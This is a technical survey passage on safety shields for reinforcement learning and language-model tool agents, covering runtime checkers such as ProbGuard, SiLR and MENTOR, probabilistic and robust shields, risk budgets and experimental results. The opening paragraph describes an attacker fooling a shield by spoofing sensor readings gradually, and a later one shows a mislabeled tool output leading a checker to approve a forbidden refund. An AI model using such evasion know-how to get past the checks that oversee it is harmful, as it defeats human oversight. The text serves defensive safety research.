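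Some false readings can be detected because they contradict the model. If the robot backs off from 1.2 metres and the sensor then shows 0.4, no modelled transition fits, so either the model or one of the readings is wrong. An attacker can avoid detection by introducing the error gradually. Suppose the robot starts 2.2 metres from the drop and moves 0.5 metres closer at each step, but the attacker makes each step look like 0.3 metres, which is within the modelled range. After four steps, the sensor shows 1 metre, but the robot is 0.2 metres from the drop. The shield allows a fifth step and the robot falls, although every reading was consistent with the one before it.

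### Language-model agents that use tools

Similar problems arise for agents built on large language models. These agents act by calling software tools, for instance to search a database or change a setting. A tool may return free text, so it is hard to list every possible next state in advance. Recent work has therefore obtained states and transitions in several ways.

*ProbGuard* (2025) models the agent and its environment together as a transition system with probabilities. Each state assigns values to the variables that describe the agent and its surroundings, and each action changes these values. ProbGuard uses the model to predict safety problems while the agent is running. The predictions can give early warning, but they don't by themselves rule out every violation.

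*SiLR* (2026) simulates each tool call the language model proposes, one step ahead and before it runs, instead of storing a transition system. It assumes that an attacker may already control the language model, so it checks the proposed call rather than trying to clean up the model's input. The check can be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

A check that tests only whether the next state is safe can also lead the agent into a state with no safe action, as the simple rule did when it let the robot hurry onto the Ledge.

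Such a check can also be too strict after something has gone wrong. *SiLR* points out that repairs may take several steps, and a rule that accepts only fully safe results blocks all of them. It instead compares the separate violations before and after the call, so that a partial repair can go ahead. This provides a way to decide what to allow when the system is already in a losing state, which the definition of a shield leaves open.

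Before the agent starts, *MENTOR* (2026) uses a program to translate a written manual and the tools' technical descriptions into formal rules about the order of steps and the values each call may contain. While the agent works, a fixed procedure checks every call against these rules, and the agent receives advice when a call fails the check. Automatic translation saves work because writing such rules by hand is slow and difficult, even for experts. But if the translation omits a rule, the checker will allow calls that the manual forbids.

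The checker's decisions also depend on what has happened so far, which tools often report in ordinary language. *MENTOR* therefore includes a labeler, which turns each tool's output into facts the checker can use. Suppose the manual requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before it issues a refund. If the labeler labels a failed identity check as successful, the checker will correctly apply the rule to a false state and allow the refund.

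## When zero risk is too strict

Because a transition system doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion outcome from a likely one, a shield computed from it may block almost every action. Once the worn patch was in the model, for example, the shield kept the robot at the Dock forever because of a one-in-a-million risk. In a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit, Heck and colleagues found that a zero-risk shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that pursued reward alone.

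The objection is right about the drawback of requiring zero risk, but whether a risk is negligible depends on how often the robot takes it. Using "fast" once, followed by the safest behaviour, leads to a fall with probability 0.002, but over a thousand such uses the chance of a fall rises to about 86%. A machine that takes a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident every second has about a 3% chance of an accident within a year, and a fleet of a hundred such machines has about a 96% chance of at least one.

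A limit on the risk of each decision therefore doesn't limit the total risk. A designer who accepts some risk has to set a limit for a whole period, for instance a 5% chance of a fall over the robot's working life. Under that limit, the robot may use "fast" 25 times. On the floor with the worn patch, the same limit allows about 128,000 deliveries if the robot always goes slow and retreats from the Ledge. Most people would accept the slow deliveries much more readily than the fast ones, but a transition system can't represent the difference, and a zero-risk shield forbids both.

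### Blocking actions by a threshold

A probabilistic shield needs a number for each action: the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action once and then behaves as safely as possible. Let $V(s)$ be the least achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and in a safe state it satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s') \, V(s').$$

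If the equation has several solutions, $V$ is the smallest. The usual way to find it, value iteration, starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applies the equation repeatedly. For the Ledge, the first round gives 0.05, because "stay" has only a 5% chance of an immediate fall. The value rises to 0.0975, 0.143 and 0.185 as each round includes falls one step later. In the fifth round it reaches 0.2, the risk of retreating, and stays there.

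The risk of an action is then the average of $V$ over its possible next states:

| State | Action | Least achievable risk after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait, go | 0 |
| Corridor | slow | 0 |
| Corridor | fast | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| Ledge | retreat | 0.2 |
| Ledge | stay | 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.24 |

The simplest shield allows every action whose risk is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it allows "fast" on every visit to the Corridor, so a robot that always chooses "fast" eventually falls with probability 1. On the Ledge, no action has a risk below the threshold, so the designer also needs a fallback rule.

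*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. Its δ-shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. The safest action is always allowed, so the shield never blocks every action.

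In the Corridor, the safest action has a risk of 0, so any positive δ blocks "fast" and the δ-shield is no more permissive than a zero-risk shield. Heck and colleagues saw this in all four of their test tasks, since zero risk was possible in each. On the Ledge, a δ of 0.8 allows both "retreat" and "stay", because 0.8 × 0.24 is below 0.2. A robot could then choose "stay" at every step until it fell, even though each choice passed the test.

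Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still violate safety with high probability. They consider a stricter test that assumes the worst possible choices after each action, but note that it may block every action. At the Dock it would block even "wait", because a robot that waits can still go out later and hurry until it falls.

Their experiments used a simplified Pac-Man game and a simulated warehouse. They first learned how the ghosts or the other vehicles move, then built a model without rewards and computed risks over the next ten steps. For one Pac-Man maze, leaving out the rewards cut the model from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$, and further shortcuts made the computation possible. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won rose from 4% without a shield to 84% with one. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the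 share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

A short lookahead can reverse the ranking of two actions. In the long run, a robot that stays on the Ledge is far more likely to fall than one that retreats and then goes slow, but over the next four steps it is slightly less likely to fall, with probability 0.185 compared with 0.2.

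### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues use a chain of three hazards to show why a limit on total risk requires memory. Each hazard causes harm with probability 0.1, and the agent can avoid the first two but not the last. Its total risk is 0.1 if it avoids both, 0.19 if it takes one of them and 0.271 if it takes both. Under a limit of 0.2, the agent may take one avoidable hazard but not two, so a shield has to record whether the agent has already taken one. A δ-shield keeps no such record, and with δ = 0.5 it allows both.

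Memory does not solve the whole problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep the total risk of every policy within the limit;
- leave every policy unchanged that already meets the limit.

The counterexample has five states. With a limit of 0.5, a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right room, and each room offers a safe action and a risky action that is certain to cause harm.

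| Choice in the left room | Choice in the right room | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 |
| risky | safe | 0.5 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 |
| risky | risky | 1 |

Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the risky action. A shield that blocks it interferes with the policy "risky on the left, safe on the right", which meets the limit. So a fully permissive shield has to allow the risky action on the left and, by the same reasoning, on the right. But then it also allows the policy that is risky in both rooms, whose total risk is 1. The agent visits only one room per run, so the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the other.

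With a limit of 0, a risky action in either room breaks the limit whatever the agent does in the other room, so the shield can block it without taking the rest of the policy into account. This is why a most permissive shield exists for zero risk but not, in general, for small risks.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield for a positive limit requires an assumption about how the agent would have behaved in situations that the current run doesn't visit. For their optimistic shield, Heck and colleagues assume that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. The shield adds up the extra risk along the current run, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and intervenes only when the sum exceeds the extra risk that the limit allows. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit. In the example with two rooms, however, it allows the risky action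 in both, because the sum in each run is only 0.5.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It keeps every policy within the limit, but it blocks both risky actions in the two rooms. In the chain of three hazards, suppose the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the first hazard. This adds 0.045 to the least achievable risk of 0.1. The optimistic shield allows it because the limit of 0.2 leaves room for an increase of 0.1. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst-case risk of 0.271, so the agent's choices must reduce the risk by at least 0.071. The coin toss reduces it by only 0.0405, so the shield overrules it.

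A shield is saturated if every policy it allows stays within the risk limit and allowing any further policy would break that limit. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. A third allows it in both rooms with probability up to 1/2. All three keep the total risk at or below 0.5, and none is more permissive than the others, so the choice between them depends on the designer or the order of the data.

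Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues know no general algorithm that computes one. They instead approximate a saturated shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and considering recorded choices one at a time. Each record contains a choice and the whole history before it. The program adds the choice to the shield if the worst total risk would stay within the limit. An offline version takes its records from a log, while an online version collects them during use and updates the shield after each episode.

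The online version has to wait until the end of the episode to update the shield. If it did so immediately, the shield would allow the risky action in whichever room the run reached, left or right. Each update would look safe, but a policy that always takes the risky action would cause harm with probability 1.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on the corridor, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks. These are their results for agents that pursued reward alone, with a risk limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the total risk, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

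| Task | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive threshold | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Larger drone task | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

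The additive threshold is a variant of the δ-shield that caps the increase in risk instead of the ratio. In the power-management task and the smaller drone task, it blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task, the agent stayed within the limit, and the threshold was more permissive than the shields with a guarantee. A threshold can work well by luck, so the designer has to check the resulting risk for each policy.

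The online and offline shields also blocked more than they had to. In the corridor, the unshielded agent already met the limit, so every blocked choice was unnecessary. The shields helped least with a random agent in the smaller drone task, where the online shield allowed 72% of choices, the same as the zero-risk shield. A random agent probably repeats few histories exactly, so permissions for single histories help it little. A memoryless version, which gives one permission per state, allowed 81% in that task, but in the corridor and the larger drone task it was often as strict as the zero-risk shield.

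The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive threshold in these tests, and the pessimistic shield was too strict. The online shield processed at least 700 queries a second and used less than 500 megabytes of additional memory, so computation was not the main obstacle. The construction typically took about 40,000 steps to get close to its final permissiveness. All of these shields require the exact probabilities of the MDP.

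### Giving the learner a risk budget

The impossibility theorem concerns shields that judge an agent's choices without knowing what it would do elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by making the agent commit itself in advance. They add a risk budget $q$ to each state, which is the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses the budget $q(s')$ it will have in each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

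$$\sum_{s'} P(s, a, s') \, q(s') \le q \quad \text{and} \quad q(s') \ge V(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The average next budget must not exceed the current one, and each state's budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. If the agent chooses its action at random, the average is also taken over the actions.

In the example with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, which permits the risky action only in the room assigned 1. It can't assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the budget.

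Suppose the delivery robot starts at the Dock with a budget of 0.05. "Go" always leads to the Corridor, so the robot arrives there with the same budget. To use "fast", it has to assign at least 0.2 to the Ledge, which takes up 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of the average and leaves at most 0.048 / 0.99, or about 0.0485, for the Dock. After 28 fast trips without landing on the Ledge, about 0.00125 remains, too little to choose "fast" with certainty again. If the robot lands on the Ledge, retreating uses up the whole 0.2, so it returns to the Corridor with a budget of 0 and may only use "slow" from then on.

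This plan allows up to 28 uses of "fast", compared with 25 for a robot that keeps hurrying after a visit to the Ledge. The robot could also assign more than 0.2 to the Ledge, which would keep some budget for later but allow fewer fast trips otherwise. The learner chooses the division that brings the most reward.

The conditions keep the total risk within the initial budget. The robot's average budget starts at 0.05 and can never rise. Fallen requires a budget of 1, because its least achievable risk is 1. The chance of being in Fallen after any number of steps is therefore at most 5%, since a higher chance would push the average budget above 0.05.

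The shield must not underestimate $V$, but ordinary value iteration approaches $V$ from below. If it stopped after the first round, it would put the least risk on the Ledge at 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the shield would let the robot hurry too often. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall therefore use methods that also compute an upper bound. If the bound is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. If the bound is only close, that policy's reward is close to the best achievable, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

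They compared their shielded learner with an unshielded learner and two learners that treat safety as a constraint during training. The tasks included grid worlds with bombs or lava and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded learner met the risk limit throughout training and reached almost the maximum reward in the grid worlds. The two constrained learners seemed to learn the constraint but did not earn good rewards in any task. Shielded learning was much slower than unshielded learning in the lava tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous and the agent has to find a way round.

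The limit applies to each episode, so risk still accumulates over training. In the lava tasks, the limit was 1% per episode. Episodes lasted up to 600 steps, so 200,000 training steps contained at least 333 episodes. The guarantee therefore allows three or more falls on average. A designer who wants to limit the risk of the entire training has to treat it as one long run or divide the total allowed risk among the episodes.

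The method needs the transition probabilities of everything relevant to safety, but not the rewards. The learner must choose budgets as well as actions, so a designer can't simply attach the method to a finished policy, as they can with the shields of Heck and colleagues.

### Between possibilities and exact probabilities

A designer often knows which transitions are possible and something about their probabilities, but not the exact values. An interval MDP can represent this partial knowledge by giving each probability a lower and an upper bound. A transition system resembles the extreme case in which every possible transition has a lower bound just above 0 and an upper bound of 1. An ordinary MDP is the other extreme, in which the two bounds are equal.

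A robust shield computes the risk of each action using the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, while an optimistic shield uses the best. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30%. If the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it. Heck and colleagues have a different kind of optimism, since they know the probabilities but not the rest of the policy.

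The intervals can come from data. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the interval around an observed frequency extends in each direction by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent took the action in that state and $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true probability. Dividing the accepted error among all the uncertain transitions gives a guarantee for the whole model. Because of the square root, halving the width of an interval takes four times as much data.

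Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues compare these guaranteed intervals, which they call PAC ("probably approximately correct"), with two other estimators. MAP gives a single number for each probability, smoothed by adding imaginary observations of every possible outcome. LUI ("linearly updating intervals") starts with a wide interval and moves each bound towards the observed frequency. In their experiments, the old bound was given the same weight as 5 or 10 observations, depending on whether the new data fitted the interval. LUIs shrink faster than PAC intervals but have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

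Suppose the robot has used "fast" 1,000 times and landed on the Ledge ten times. It retreated each time and fell twice, and somebody put it back at the Dock after each fall. With an accepted error of 10% for the whole model and the settings of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, the estimates are roughly:

| Estimator | "Fast" leads to the Ledge | "Retreat" fails | Risk of "fast" used by a robust shield |
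|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| MAP | 0.019 | 0.39 | 0.007 |
| LUI | 0.010 to 0.020 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.012 |
| PAC | up to 0.060 | up to 0.70 | 0.042 |

MAP has no intervals, so its shield uses the estimate. With a limit of 0.01, the MAP shield allows "fast", but the robust LUI and PAC shields block it. After 1,000 uses and two falls, the guaranteed estimate is still about 20 times too high, mainly because the data include so few retreats. Collecting enough data to justify a small risk can require many violations.

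### An adaptive shield

The adaptive method of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues starts with only the graph of possible transitions, then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the probabilities from all the transitions observed so far.
2. Compute a shield from the estimates.
3. Train the agent for a number of episodes, 1,000 by default, and record every transition.

The default shield is robust and uses LUI. It allows an action if the agent can then stay safe over the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Like a δ-shield, it considers only the current state and ignores risks the agent has already taken.

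Before the agent has any data, each uncertain transition could have nearly any probability between 0 and 1. An action that can lead to a losing state then has a worst-case risk close to 1 if the shield looks far enough ahead, while an action that keeps the agent among the winning states has a risk of 0. In winning states, the first robust shield therefore allows the same actions as the zero-risk shield and blocks "fast". Data can later lead it to allow more actions.

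But a robot that never uses "fast" collects no data about it, and the shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when exploring. One decision in 20 is a random choice among all actions, so the robot would use "fast" about once in every 40 decisions in the Corridor. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five test environments. However, the shield provides no protection during the random choices.

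The five environments had between 202 and 2,000 states. Averaged over 100 training runs, the final policies under the default shield had these results:

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Avoid another plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | Reach a goal behind a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | Reach goals while avoiding holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
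| Crossroads | Choose a safe road or a more rewarding, risky one | 5.12 | 0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

At the crossroads, the unshielded agent took the risky road and earned 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned 30.35 but almost always crashed, with 99.2% of episodes unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, it was about as safe but earned less than half as much, because that shield was computed without knowledge of the true probabilities.

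The aircraft result exceeds 5% because the limit applies to each state and the shield can fall back on the safest available actions. In that environment, it did so most of the time. Robust estimates did not always produce safer policies. Frequently visited states have narrower intervals and so look safer than unfamiliar ones, which means the shield may keep the agent on an imperfect route when a safer one exists. An optimistic shield lets the agent try other routes.

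The lookahead also had a large effect. At the crossroads, the shield let the agent choose the risky road when the lookahead was at most 75 steps, but not when it was 100. In the gravity environment, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

More frequent updates had mixed results. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the reward rose from 57.05 to 78.71 in the sinkholes environment but fell from 5.27 to −10.74 in the antlion environment. Each new shield changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

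### Risk budgets with uncertain probabilities

The adaptive shield learns without exact probabilities but does not guarantee a limit on total risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2026 work on robust shielding provides that guarantee by combining risk budgets with sets of possible probabilities. The average next budget must stay within the current budget even if an adversary chooses the actual probabilities from these sets.

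Suppose the robot's data show that "fast" leads to the Ledge with probability at most 0.02 and that "retreat" fails with probability at most 0.3. The Ledge now needs a budget of at least 0.3, and each use of "fast" takes up 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 instead of 0.002. If the robot starts with a budget of 0.05 and stops using "fast" once it has visited the Ledge, it may use "fast" 9 times instead of 28. More data would narrow the sets of possible probabilities and bring the number of uses closer to 28.

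If the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield meets the limit on total risk. The guarantee therefore holds with the same confidence as the estimates, which was 95% in the experiments. With an exact risk calculation, the best policy that follows the shield also earns at least as much reward as the best policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the sets. As the sets shrink around the true values, the latter policy approaches the best one for the real MDP. In the experiments, small samples led to low rewards and risks well below the limit. With more data, the rewards came close to those of a shield computed from the exact probabilities.

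This method requires a way to collect the data before training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator that can sample every action in every state, and either a known transition graph or a known minimum probability. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues assume no such simulator, so their agent must gather data by acting in the environment from its usual starting state. Without a simulator, somebody would have to place a physical robot on the Ledge repeatedly to find out how often "retreat" fails.

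Other researchers try to do without a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) adds a risk budget to each state but estimates risks with a learned critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theoretical results cover only deterministic environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate whether an entire option, a plan that lasts several steps, will finish safely. In LogiCity, a simulated navigation environment, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was about the same.
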